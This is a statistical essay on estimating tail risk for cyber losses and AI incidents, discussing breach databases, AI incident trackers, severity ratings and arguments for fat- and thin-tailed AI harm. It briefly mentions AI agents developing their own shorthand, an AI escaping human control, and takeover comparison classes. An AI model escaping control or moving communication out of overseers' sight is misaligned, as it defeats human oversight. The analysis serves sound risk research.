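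The chance of being recorded cannot exceed 1, so the distortion ends at the size where the record becomes complete. Suppose the true index is 1.2 and the record contains one in ten events at the threshold, a share that rises with the square root of event size until it reaches 100 percent at 100 times the threshold. A Hill fit to all the recorded events gives an index of about 0.75, which implies an infinite mean although the true mean is finite. The fit also implies that 1 in 980 recorded events is larger than 10,000 times the threshold, but the true figure is 1 in 10,600. Raising the threshold to 100 times its original value recovers the correct index but leaves only 2.4 percent of the recorded events.

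Breach records are very incomplete at moderate sizes. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette cite a survey in which 28 percent of firms had suffered a breach of fewer than 100,000 records within a year. At that rate, the roughly 109,000 US firms with more than 100 employees would have about 30,000 such breaches a year. The public database of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a US non-profit, listed 8,754 breaches of all sizes in about 14 years, or roughly one for every 50 that the survey implies. If the recorded share rose steadily from 1 in 50 at 10,000 records to all breaches at 10 million, b would be 0.57. An apparent index of 0.7 would then correspond to a true index of 1.27, and the mean would be finite. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how the share rises with size, but the assumption isn't extreme.

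Maillart and Sornette attribute the bend in the distribution below 70,000 records to missing events. They argue that millions of compromised home computers must produce a huge number of tiny thefts that never reach the database. But a log-normal distribution would also bend there, even if every event were reported. And if missing events do explain the bend, reporting may still be incomplete above 70,000 records, where the power-law fit begins.

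Selective reporting is a less likely explanation for the falling index of hacks. US states have gradually adopted disclosure laws, which should add more small breaches to the record and so raise the estimated index. Reporting delays don't explain the fall either. They make the counts for the most recent years too low, but in the 2011 and 2012 data the delay had no apparent relation to breach size.

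For dollar losses, the selection is more severe. Malavasi and colleagues began with 132,126 cyber events collected by Advisen, a commercial data firm, but could use only 3,792, or 2.9 percent, because the rest lacked a recorded loss or details of the company. Most of their Hill estimates are below 1, implying an infinite mean. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, instead found a finite mean using complaints filed with the French Gendarmerie. Police complaints can include small losses that would never reach the news. But the complainants were also mostly individuals and small businesses outside the big cities, who have less to lose, so the different results could be due as much to who the victims were as to how the losses were reported.

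The recorded sizes can also be wrong. Early reports put the breach at Court Ventures, a data broker, at 200 million records, and later reports put it at 3.1 million. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, tried leaving out some of the largest and most doubtful losses in the Advisen data. The estimated tail index varied greatly with the number of losses they left out and with the estimator, and the resulting insurance premiums ranged from affordable to prohibitive.

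### One breach or a thousand

A breach at a shared supplier can count as one event or as a separate event at each client. Suppose 100 breaches above 50,000 records give an estimated index of 0.7, and an attack on a supplier then exposes 100,000 records at each of 1,000 clients. The index falls to 0.67 if the attack counts as one breach of 100 million records, but rises to 1.32, with a textbook standard error of only 0.04, if it counts as 1,000 breaches. The fitted tail therefore has an infinite mean under the first rule and a finite mean under the second. The second estimate looks much more precise only because the formula treats the 1,000 clients as independent.

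Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette note that listing the clients separately gives more detail, provided that the model treats them as dependent. An insurer of individual firms may want that list, but forecasting catastrophes requires the total. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette also exclude collections that criminals assemble from earlier breaches, such as one of 773 million records, because including them would count the same records twice. The question of whether to split an event also arises in terrorism data, where the RAND-MIPT database counts the attacks of 11 September 2001 as three events.

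### Cyber catastrophes and cyber kittens

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, from September 2026, deals with a record too short to test. A catalogue by Tom Johansmeyer lists 24 cyber events in 30 years with economic losses of at least $800 million, only six of them in the last decade. The paper therefore adds "cyber kittens", events that hit more than one organisation but cost less than $1 billion.

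The kittens come from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. Google's Gemini, a language model, used each claim's description to classify it as isolated or part of a wider event, and to name the event. A second pass merged different names for the same event, producing more than 150 events from over 5,000 claims. A manual check found errors in 4 of 300 claims assigned to events and in none of 300 claims labelled isolated. Two of the four errors were claims assigned to the wrong event.

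Insurance payments are a poor measure of economic loss because deductibles exclude small losses and policy limits cap large ones. The paper instead measures an event by the number of organisations that filed claims, weighted to adjust for years with fewer claims. By this measure, the four catastrophes of the period rank first, second, third and seventh. The largest is the hack of MOVEit, a file-transfer program.

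The power law passes the goodness-of-fit test (p = 0.524) with a tail index of 0.74, so each tenfold increase in size makes an event about 5.5 times rarer. In 10,000 bootstrap samples, the log-normal and the power law with a cut-off both fit slightly better on average, but not significantly. The paper nevertheless extrapolates only the pure power law, because its aim is a worst-case bound.

| Size relative to MOVEit | Average time between events (years) | Standard deviation (years) |
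|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 3 |
| 10 times | 28 | 40 |
| 100 times | 206 | 621 |
| 250 times | 474 | 1,904 |
| 1,000 times | 906 | 4,486 |

The paper assumes that the MOVEit loss was $2 billion. On that basis, it estimates that a $200 billion loss would occur about once in 206 years, and it describes this as manageable for insurers.

The table averages return periods, which makes the risk look smaller than the fits imply. If half the bootstrap samples gave a return period of 50 years and half gave 350, the average would be 200 years, but the average annual probability would be 1.1 percent, or one event in 88 years. The effect on the 206-year figure could be large, because the standard deviation is three times the mean. The last row also looks like an error, because an average of power-law return periods has to grow at least as steeply at large sizes as at smaller ones. That would put the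 figure for 1,000 times MOVEit above 1,600 years.

Converting counts of victim organisations into dollar losses requires another assumption, about how losses grow with the number of victims. If losses grow as the number of victims to the power of k, the tail index for losses is 0.74/k, which is 0.57 for k = 1.3 and 0.93 for k = 0.8. Four catastrophes with broadly similar losses are not enough to determine k. Victim counts also have a ceiling, because an event cannot produce claims from more firms than the insurers cover.

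Missing victims are a smaller problem. If the claims data cover one victim in 20, an event with 20 victims has a 26 percent chance of producing the two claims it needs to enter the record, but an event with 200 victims is almost certain to produce them. Missing victims therefore mainly affect which of the smallest events are recorded, and a suitable threshold excludes those events.

The main assumption is that kittens and catastrophes follow one distribution. The goodness-of-fit test can't establish this, because only four of the more than 150 events are catastrophes, too few to affect the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance much. Johansmeyer's longer catalogue gives a reason to doubt the assumption. If the MOVEit loss is taken as $1 billion, nine events in 28 years were at least ten times as costly, whereas the fit predicts about one. If such events occurred independently at the predicted rate,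 the chance of nine or more would be about one in a million.

The paper replies that 82 percent of the losses in the catalogue date from 1998 to 2004, and that only one event since 2005 was ten times as costly as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage (which it estimates at $1.7 billion). That is a reasonable defence of the estimate for recent years, but it means the rate of catastrophes has changed greatly within three decades. Using five years of claims to estimate what happens once in 206 years assumes that the rate will not change again.

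The paper also explains why the tail might be thinner than its power law. During the NotPetya attack, companies not yet infected shut down their computers as word spread. If large attacks regularly provoke this response, they will stop growing sooner than small ones, and a fit to small events will overstate the risk of catastrophe.

### Dragon kings

Conversely, the largest events may come from a mechanism that small events do not share. Sornette and others call such events "dragon kings". Reich and Porter make a similar point in their comparison with thunderstorms and tropical storms.

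Suppose that ordinary events follow a power law with an index of 1.5, but one event in 1,000 comes from another process and always exceeds 10,000 times the threshold. Under the power law, the chance of an event that large is one in a million, which is about 1,000 times too low. A record of 500 events has a 61 percent chance of containing no event from the second process, and an analyst could not detect that process from such a record.

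Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette estimated that no breach could exceed about 200 million records in 2015, and that this maximum would grow by half within five years. The evidence for a limit looked overwhelming (p ≈ 10⁻⁷). But they cautioned that extreme value theory cannot account for an unobserved regime beyond the usual distribution, and pointed out that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. Breach data up to September 2017 included a hack of 3 billion records, 15 times the estimated maximum for 2015.

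That hack was an outlier only relative to the fitted maximum, however, so it need not have been a dragon king. With an index of 0.37 and no upper limit, 1 in 59 breaches above 50,000 records would exceed 3 billion. At the observed rate of 76 breaches above 50,000 records a year, more than one a year would exceed 3 billion.

It is hard to identify a dragon king by its size when the ordinary tail is heavy. In a sample from a power law with tail index a, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^(−a). With a = 0.7, the largest is at least ten times the second in one sample in five, and at least 720 times the second in about one in a hundred. The New York attack of 2001 killed 5.5 times as many people as the next deadliest attack. With an index of 1.4, the chance of a ratio at least that large is about 9 percent.

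A claim that dragon kings exist therefore needs evidence of a separate mechanism, preferably identified before the event. For cyber losses, possible mechanisms include war between states and the failure of a cloud provider that thousands of firms share. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette leave out attacks on critical infrastructure, which could cost more than 1 percent of a region's GDP according to other studies. No such attack had happened when they wrote, and they call the frequency of these attacks deeply uncertain. If a different mechanism causes them than causes the events in the claims data, adding more kittens would make the fitted index more precise without improving the estimate of how often such attacks occur.

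## What AI incident records measure

Breach databases are incomplete, but most of their entries include the number of records leaked. Most AI incident records include no comparable measure of size. Editors collect reports of very different harms, from wrongful arrests to voice-cloning scams, and a language model rates the severity of each on a short scale. Researchers can't estimate a tail index from these ratings. Some incident records include a dollar figure or death toll, but the largest of these figures can depend on what the editors accept as an AI incident.

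### How an incident enters the record

Much research on AI harms uses the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public catalogue maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors decide whether each one describes a new incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of an incident as any alleged harm or "near harm" to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. The definition therefore includes cases such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights.

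The database had about 750 incidents in 2024, and its numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026. Some of that growth comes from where the editors chose to look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. At least 15 concern Kosovo, because Atherton, one of the editors, noticed manipulated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns that such clusters do not measure how often harms occur.

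The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, uses software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD listing had about 17,000 entries in September 2026, roughly ten times as many as the AIID, but it includes hazards, events that could lead to harm. One entry that month was an experiment in which AI agents in simulated environments developed their own shorthand. The monitor used a different detection method before November 2024, according to OECD's *Event Registry data*, so counts from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

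### Who rates the severity

The AI Incident Tracker, a project of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), adds severity ratings to the AIID's incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* gives the current total as 1,600 incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the export of 10 June 2026, which held 1,498. Each incident is rated for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and loss of privacy. Each kind has three ratings, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, so the export has 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in all.

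*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how a language model assigns the ratings in two steps. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates the harms from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that for about 20 percent of incidents, the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's on a scale of 0 to 10. In June 2025 the AI Incident Tracker (2025) switched to a scale of 1 to 5 and re-rated every incident, but the 2026 export also contains zeros.

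Errors of this size matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Suppose each level has a fifth as many incidents as the one below, and the model rates one incident in ten a level too high and another one in ten a level too low. About 38 percent of the incidents rated 4 would then be 3s.

Human raters don't provide a firm standard either, because they seem to agree only weakly on how severe an AI incident is. In a pilot study reported in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on all ten kinds of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several language models matched the experts' final consensus at least that closely, which suggests that the models do about as well as a person.

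An older severity scale in the AI Incident Database mixes harm with near misses, so an incident can count as "severe" if a few people were almost killed. Such a scale may suit safety engineers, who want to learn from near misses, but researchers can't use its upper levels to estimate the tail of the distribution of deaths.

### Why the ratings contain no tail index

A rating of 4 means more harm than a rating of 3, but not how much more. The Hill estimator needs exactly that information, because it averages the logarithms of severity ratios. Suppose that the number of incidents falls by a factor of c with each level, and that each level means r times as much harm as the one below. If severity follows a power law, its tail index is

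a = ln c / ln r

The ratings provide c, but r has to come from somewhere else. The table shows what happens when the counts fall fivefold per level.

| Assumed meaning of one level | Implied tail | Chance of exceeding 1,000 × the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times the harm | Power law, a = 0.35 | 1 in 11 |
| 10 times the harm | Power law, a = 0.70 | 1 in 125 |
| 3 times the harm | Power law, a = 1.46 | 1 in 25,000 |
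| A fixed amount of added harm, equal to the threshold | Exponential | 1 in 10^698 |

The mean is infinite in the first two rows and finite in the other two. The counts are identical in all four, so no statistical test on the ratings can distinguish the rows. More incidents would allow a more precise estimate of c but would give no information about r.

Attaching numbers to the levels helps only if the numbers are right. MIT FutureTech did this for a related scale in a survey of experts. For financial loss, level 2 starts at $10,000, level 3 at $1 million, level 4 at $100 million and level 5 at $100 billion. Levels 2 to 4 each span a factor of 100, but level 4 ends at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion has no level. For deaths, level 3 covers 1 to 99, level 4 goes up to a million and level 5 covers anything higher. A step up the scale therefore means something different for deaths than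 for dollars. Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally bad across different kinds of harm.

The tracker's model may not apply the survey's dollar limits. Giudici and colleagues report 1,166 incidents rated 1 for direct financial harm and ten rated 5. Under the survey's limits, each of those ten would have cost at least $100 billion. Ten direct losses that large would be hard to overlook, so either the tracker's limits are lower or the model overrated some incidents.

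The tail index for these incidents is therefore uncertain. At most 332 are rated 2 or higher, and ten of those are rated 5. With the survey's limits, the ratio of these counts implies an index of at most 0.22, which is an extremely heavy tail. If each level instead meant three times the harm of the one below, the index could be as high as 1.06.

### Why concentration is not a tail estimate

Giudici and colleagues avoid giving the levels numerical values. They use Gini indices, which economists know as measures of inequality in income. For each kind of harm they make a table with five rows, one per severity level, and three columns, one per pathway (direct, indirect and inferred). Each cell holds the number of incidents with that rating. Their main index is

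R = (1 / 2dn²) Σ_i Σ_j √( Σ_s (a_is − a_js)² / ā_s² )

where n = 5 is the number of levels, d = 3 the number of pathways, a_is the count at level i on pathway s, and ā_s the average count per level on that pathway. R is zero if the incidents are spread evenly over the five levels, and it rises as they bunch together.

Environmental harm scores highest on the index, at 0.4612, followed by damage to infrastructure at 0.4592. Malicious content scores lowest, at 0.3592. But the index does not depend on which rating the incidents cluster around. The formula would give 0.8/√3, or 0.4619, whether every incident were rated 1 or every incident were rated 5. Environmental harm scores almost this maximum because nearly all its ratings are "negligible". According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident has a direct environmental rating above 1.

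A simpler measure confirms that the ranking reverses the order of severity. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) proposed a score that rises as ratings move towards the top of the scale. For direct harms, malicious content has the highest score and environmental harm the lowest. Giudici and colleagues calculate a second Gini index, based on volumes, which ranks the ten kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of that score. They caution that a high Gini value does not by itself mean greater severity, but suggest that the categories with the highest values may deserve closer examination. A high value is not a good reason to examine them more closely, since those categories have the lowest share of serious ratings.

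A Gini index of actual dollar losses would be more informative, but it would not identify the tail either, because it summarises how total losses are divided among all events, and many different tails can give the same value. For a power law with a above 1, the Gini index is 1/(2a − 1), so an index of 0.6 implies a = 1.33. A log-normal with σ = 1.19 has the same index. The chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 times the mean is about 1 in 63,000 under the power law and 1 in 13 billion under the log-normal.

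### A $6 billion inclusion decision

Suppose hackers steal $6 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, partly by hijacking one of its AI tools. The other steps in the theft need no AI.

Editors could reasonably disagree about whether to record this theft as an AI incident. The AIID's definition only requires that an AI system be involved, so the theft seems to qualify. The OECD's draft definition, as summarised in techUK's *OECD incident report* (2024), covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Under that wording, whether the theft counts depends on how much the hijacked tool contributed to it. A rule requiring AI to be the main cause would probably exclude it.

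For comparison, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites a scam that cost $25.6 million as a high-profile case. The largest sum in the titles Atherton lists is $75 million, the proceeds of scam networks linked to one AI-powered platform, and the hypothetical theft is 80 times as large.

In a hypothetical record of 20 AI-related losses above $1 million with an estimated tail index of 1.2, adding the $6 billion theft lowers the estimate to 0.83. The fitted mean changes from $6 million to infinity, and the estimated chance that a loss in the tail exceeds $1 billion rises from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 300. The 95 percent intervals for the index are 0.73 to 1.78 without the theft and 0.51 to 1.22 with it. Both include 1, as in the earlier ten-event example, so we cannot tell from either version of the record whether the mean is finite.

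Whether to include the theft depends on the study's question. A study of what AI systems do by themselves could exclude it, while a study of what happens when companies give AI tools access to money should probably include it. The analyst needs to choose the inclusion rule before looking at the event sizes, because choosing it afterwards amounts to choosing the tail index.

A five-level scale would only hide the problem. Under the thresholds in the MIT FutureTech survey, the $6 billion theft would get a 4, the same rating as a $100 million loss.

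### One event, many or none

When an AI product harms many people in the same way, the AIID's editors have to decide how many incidents to record. In July 2026, Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake over harmless images, which the editors recorded as one incident. They recorded two incidents when scammers used AI-generated images of two Florida households' missing dogs. If severity means the number of people affected and the threshold is 1,000, the Discord case is in the tail. Had the editors logged each ban separately, the same harm would have added more than 8,000 events of size one, none of them in the tail.

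Some cases have no natural unit to count. Dutch authorities wrongly accused many families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues note that an editor could treat the whole scandal as one incident or each family as a separate one, and that it is unclear when the harm began or ended. For repeated failures of one system, the AIID's editors have proposed recording "variants", which have the same causes, system and type of harm as a known incident. A total of the variants would include only those that somebody reported.

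Other harms may never enter the record. If a chatbot has 10 million users and gives one in 10,000 of them advice that injures them, it hurts a thousand people, as many as a major disaster. But each of them may see only a private misfortune, and journalists have nothing to report. Paeth and colleagues also point to recommendation systems, whose effects may be spread over thousands of people and be invisible in any one of them. The AIID's editors include such harms when they find them, though these incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare.

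The main worry with data breaches was that small events go unreported, which makes the tail look too heavy. With diffuse AI harms, the tail could instead look too light, because some of the events that affected the most people may be missing from the records.

The number of people affected is also ambiguous, because it can mean people harmed or people exposed to risk. The OECD monitor lists ClarityCheck, a face-search service that left more than 9 million facial images publicly accessible. Millions of people were exposed to risk, but the number harmed could be anything from zero upwards. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Number of People Affected* charts incidents in which more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people were either harmed or exposed. If an analyst put both counts in one column, the largest values would probably be exposures, and the fitted tail would describe database size more than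 harm.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger losses

In the July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues try to get around some of these problems by comparing the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. AI has no equivalent of road deaths per mile driven, so they build one index of incidents and one of usage, both covering 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series. One counts AIID incidents involving generative or frontier AI, one counts lawsuits over such systems, and two draw on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own disclosures, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages users of Gemini and ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which counts twice. Trout and colleagues divide each series by its 2023 value before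 averaging, then repeat the calculation leaving out each series in turn.

| Index | 2025 value (2023 = 1) | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3.77 | 2.54 to 5.94 |
| Usage | 19.26 | 15.13 to 33.58 |
| Incidents relative to usage | 0.196 | 0.112 to 0.309 |

Incidents per unit of use thus fell by about 80 percent, and by at least 69 percent when Trout and colleagues left out any one series. The rate also fell in 35 of the 36 cases where they left out two. The exception used only the company disclosures for incidents, and its incident index rose to 146 times its 2023 value, which they attribute largely to missing data for 2023.

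These checks show that no single series produces the result. They can't reveal an error common to several series, such as a growing proportion of failures that never become public. If the proportion made public had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level, the fall alone could account for the entire decline. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AIID has grown. The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both incidents and usage shows a much smaller change over a shorter period. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. This figure is also hard to interpret, because a company that invests more in detection finds more violations.

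Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing, but they rely on named cases to show it. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements in its AI search results, blaming them for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. The examples for 2026 are wrongful death suits that could each settle for millions. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses could become heavy-tailed if little is done to control extreme risks, and they acknowledge that the incident ratio does not measure how losses are distributed.

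The examples are weak evidence that the tail is getting heavier. Even if the distribution stays the same, the largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/a). With 3.77 times as many incidents, the largest would typically be about 3.8 times as severe at a = 1 and 6.7 times at a = 0.7. The jump from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much bigger than that, but nothing suggests that the refund was the largest AI-related loss of 2022.

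The starting point also depends on which systems count. The tracker includes a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, with a rating of 4 for direct physical harm. A list that included older kinds of automation would therefore begin with that incident rather than a refund.

The report's main sponsors have a commercial interest in its conclusions, because a falling incident rate suggests that insurers can cover AI profitably and growing losses suggest that customers need the cover. Its corresponding author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the incident analysis, and its many co-authors include employees of the insurers Generali and QBE and the broker Aon. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose disclosures make up half the incident series, are also co-authors. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and the appendix is unusually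 open about their weaknesses, but an independent replication would be useful.

Neither this incident analysis nor the work of Giudici and colleagues estimates a tail index for AI harms in deaths, dollars or people affected. It is unclear whether anyone else has published such an estimate. Anyone estimating one from the AIID would first have to extract the sizes of the harms from the underlying reports. Of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, at least seven have titles that state a sum of money. These sums are in three currencies and range from about $2,000 to $75 million.

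## The arguments for fat-tailed and for thin-tailed AI harm

No tail has been fitted for AI harms in deaths or dollars, so anyone confident about that tail is relying on an argument. One argument infers a power law from a few severe incidents among many minor ones, or from a resemblance to cyber losses and wars, and then infers a risk of catastrophe from the power law. The opposite argument concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is low because thousands of incidents have occurred without one. Both are reconstructions, because no published work seems to state either in full.

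### From skewed incidents to a power law

The fat-tail argument has four steps:

1. Most recorded AI incidents are minor and a few are severe.
2. Severities as skewed as this follow a power law.
3. The power law continues far beyond the largest incident on record.
4. A catastrophe is therefore likely enough to plan for.

Trout and colleagues come closest to claiming that AI harm is fat-tailed, though they say only that losses "could become heavy-tailed". Their main reason is that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, which they call "textbook conditions for heavy-tailed loss distributions". The online essay *AGI as a Black Swan Event* comes closer to claiming a power law. It says that black swans (rare, extreme and unpredicted events) tend to follow "long-tailed distributions such as the power-law distribution", and that the creation of artificial general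 intelligence could be a black swan. *Position* (2025) argues that catastrophic failures are "inevitable" in complex AI systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* says the same of severe incidents, citing normal accident theory, which concerns failure in complex systems.

The incident ratings support the first step, but skew does not imply a power law. A thin-tailed distribution such as the log-normal can be more skewed than a power law. Under the log-normal fitted to malicious data breaches, with a σ of about 3.3, the largest 1 percent of breaches would account for about 84 percent of all exposed records. Under the power law behind the 80/20 rule, the largest 1 percent account for about 53 percent of the total.

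Even if extreme events are inevitable, their sizes need not follow a power law. *Position* defines a black swan as a large gap between how well a plan does in an AI system's model of the world and how well it does in reality. A proof that such gaps must occur wouldn't show how often they reach a given size. Even if sizes follow an exponential distribution, some event will exceed any given size after enough events, so the useful question is how long that takes.

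A better reason to expect extreme events is that harm can spread. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, a page of the textbook AI Safety, Ethics, and Society, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't attack many people at once, but a fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires can do most of the damage. This is a sound reason to expect a heavy tail, but not to expect a power law over other heavy-tailed distributions. In the re-test of 24 data sets, the forest-fire data did not fit a pure power law, and a power law with a cut-off fitted better.

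In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to derive the power law from theory. In the model, some property of an AI system, such as its computing resources, fluctuates randomly. The system causes no loss until this property exceeds a critical value. The system then jumps to a new state, and the loss depends on how far the property exceeds that value. Perrier concludes that the tail of the loss distribution is "Pareto-like", meaning it resembles a power law.

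Whether that follows depends on how Y varies with d. If Y grows as d^q, then

P(Y > y) = P(d > y^(1/q))

With exponentially distributed d, the losses are exponential at q = 1 and stretched exponential at q = 2. They follow a power law only if d does. If Y is instead proportional to d^(−q), losses grow without limit close to the critical value and are milder further past it. An ordinary distribution of d then gives a power law with a tail index of 1/q. Perrier's proof assumes infinite losses at the critical value, but in the worked example the state starts at zero there and grows as the square root of d. The power law comes from the assumptions, and the paper has no data to test them.

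In *Cozy Catastrophes*, Shalizi attacked the third step, extending the curve beyond the record, since a cut-off that a short record can't reveal would make the largest events far rarer. Even without a cut-off, the fourth step depends on the index *a*, because some fat tails still make catastrophes too rare to be a practical concern. Suppose that 100 AI incidents a year kill at least one person and that deaths per incident follow a power law from one upwards. An incident that kills at least a million people would then happen about once in 160 years if *a* = 0.7, but once in 10 million years if *a* = 1.5.

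### Borrowing an exponent from another harm

An analyst who lacks data on AI harms can take the exponent from a harm with better records. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes this as a temporary measure. In one example, an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods in a warehouse. The analyst starts with the known distribution of picking times for ordinary robots, then assumes that with a small probability ε the AI fails in a way that ordinary robots don't. The sizes of those failures follow a generalized Pareto distribution with a positive shape ξ. Experts choose ε and ξ by judgement, and the analyst revises them as data arrive.

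The revision would be slow for ξ, where it matters most. If the experts set ε at 1 in 1,000, the analyst can expect one observation from the extreme component after 1,000 tasks, far too few to estimate ξ. Yet raising ξ from 0.5 to 1.43 (lowering the tail index from 2 to 0.7) makes a failure exceeding 1,000 times the distribution's scale about 1,500 times as likely. Goodness-of-fit tests would mostly check the ordinary picking times.

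The choice of comparison domain matters as much. AI harms resemble cyber losses, wars and terrorist attacks in some respects, but the estimated tail index is about 0.7 for cyber losses and wars and about 1.4 for terrorist attacks. At 0.7, one tail event in 126 exceeds 1,000 times the threshold, compared with one in 16,000 at 1.4.

Analysts have drawn opposite conclusions even from the record of wars. Cirillo and Taleb found a tail so heavy that its mean would be infinite without a limit on deaths. The forum post *Can a conflict cause human extinction? Yet again, not on priors* fits 111 types of distribution to annual conflict deaths between 1400 and 2000 as a share of world population, and fits power laws to ever higher parts of the tail. It concludes that, on priors, a conflict cannot cause human extinction.

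Borrowing a tail index from another kind of harm is easier to defend when the same mechanism produces both tails. If criminals use AI to steal data from the same companies as before, and the spread of company sizes produces the tail of breach sizes, the old index may still apply even if thefts become more frequent. That reasoning doesn't extend to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. It is weakest for an AI that escapes human control. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, calls this "in a real sense unprecedented" but still collects possible comparison classes, which can provide a starting point for a forecast. Estimates of the index for data breaches alone range from 0.3 to 0.7, so a borrowed index needs at least that much uncertainty, plus more for the difference between the two harms.

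### Thousands of incidents without a catastrophe

The simpler argument, for thin tails, is that incident databases record many AI failures but no catastrophes, and that future failures will resemble past ones, so a catastrophe must be very unlikely.

El Louadi (2025) makes the closest published argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, though it is based on missing phenomena instead of incidents. El Louadi finds no recorded case of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, sixty years after the mathematician I. J. Good described the idea, and argues that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about a near-term existential catastrophe.

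How large that update should be depends on what the rival hypothesis predicted. Suppose someone in 1965 gave even odds that an intelligence explosion would happen within 100 years, with every year equally likely. After 60 years without one, that probability should drop from 50 to 29 percent. But someone who expected an explosion only once AI matched human researchers would also have predicted none in those 60 years, and has no reason to update. El Louadi's evidence about capabilities, which described models as "narrow" in November 2025, has also become outdated quickly. Trout and colleagues report that in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser without human help.

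*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses a longer record. It argues that the mere presence of technology can't raise the risk far above its historical rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe as the essay defines it. The strength of this argument depends on the number of comparable technologies. If there were 100, a 3 percent chance of catastrophe for each new one would still be consistent with the record.

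That figure comes from a standard calculation, which also applies to incidents. If each of n independent incidents has probability p of being a catastrophe, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of a clean record is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The MIT data that Giudici and colleagues analysed contain 1,498 incidents. If none was a catastrophe, such as one that killed a million people, the probability that an incident is a catastrophe has an upper limit of 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500, at 95 percent confidence.

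That limit is too high to be reassuring. The AIID, the source of these incidents, adds about 590 a year at its mid-2026 pace, so the upper limit would mean more than one catastrophe a year. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 percent a year would take about 177,000 incidents without a catastrophe, or three centuries of records at the current pace.

Counting the missing incidents wouldn't change the limit on catastrophes per year. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats database counts as a lower bound because AI harms are so widely underreported. If the true number of incidents were 100 times higher, the limit on catastrophes per incident would be 100 times lower, but there would be 100 times as many incidents a year.

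The 0.2 percent limit also assumes that incidents are independent. If they came in groups of four with a common cause, 1,498 incidents would be as informative as about 375 independent ones, and the limit would be 0.8 percent. If the danger depended mainly on conditions that change from year to year, such as which models are in use, the relevant sample size would be the number of years. Four years without a catastrophe are consistent with a catastrophe rate of up to 0.75 a year.

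The clean record also provides little evidence about whether the tail is fat or thin. Even if all 1,498 incidents had killed at least one person, a power law starting at one death would be consistent with the record, at the same confidence level, for any index above 0.45. With an index of 0.7, the chance of no incident with a million deaths would be 91 percent. Under a thin tail it would be close to 100 percent, so the clean record is only about 1.1 times as likely under a thin tail as under this power law.

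Some of the people most worried about AI reject the premise that future failures will resemble past ones. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that "superintelligences don't give warning shots" and that a clear AI disaster short of extinction would almost certainly come from a much less capable system than the kind that could kill everyone. If that is right, 1,498 incidents with today's systems provide almost no evidence about the risk of extinction. Anyone who takes this view must also give up the fat-tail argument from incident records, because it relies on those same incidents as evidence for a catastrophe.

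### How often records fall

New records are common whether the tail is fat or thin, so a run of ever larger losses, such as the one Trout and colleagues describe, does not by itself show that the tail is fat.

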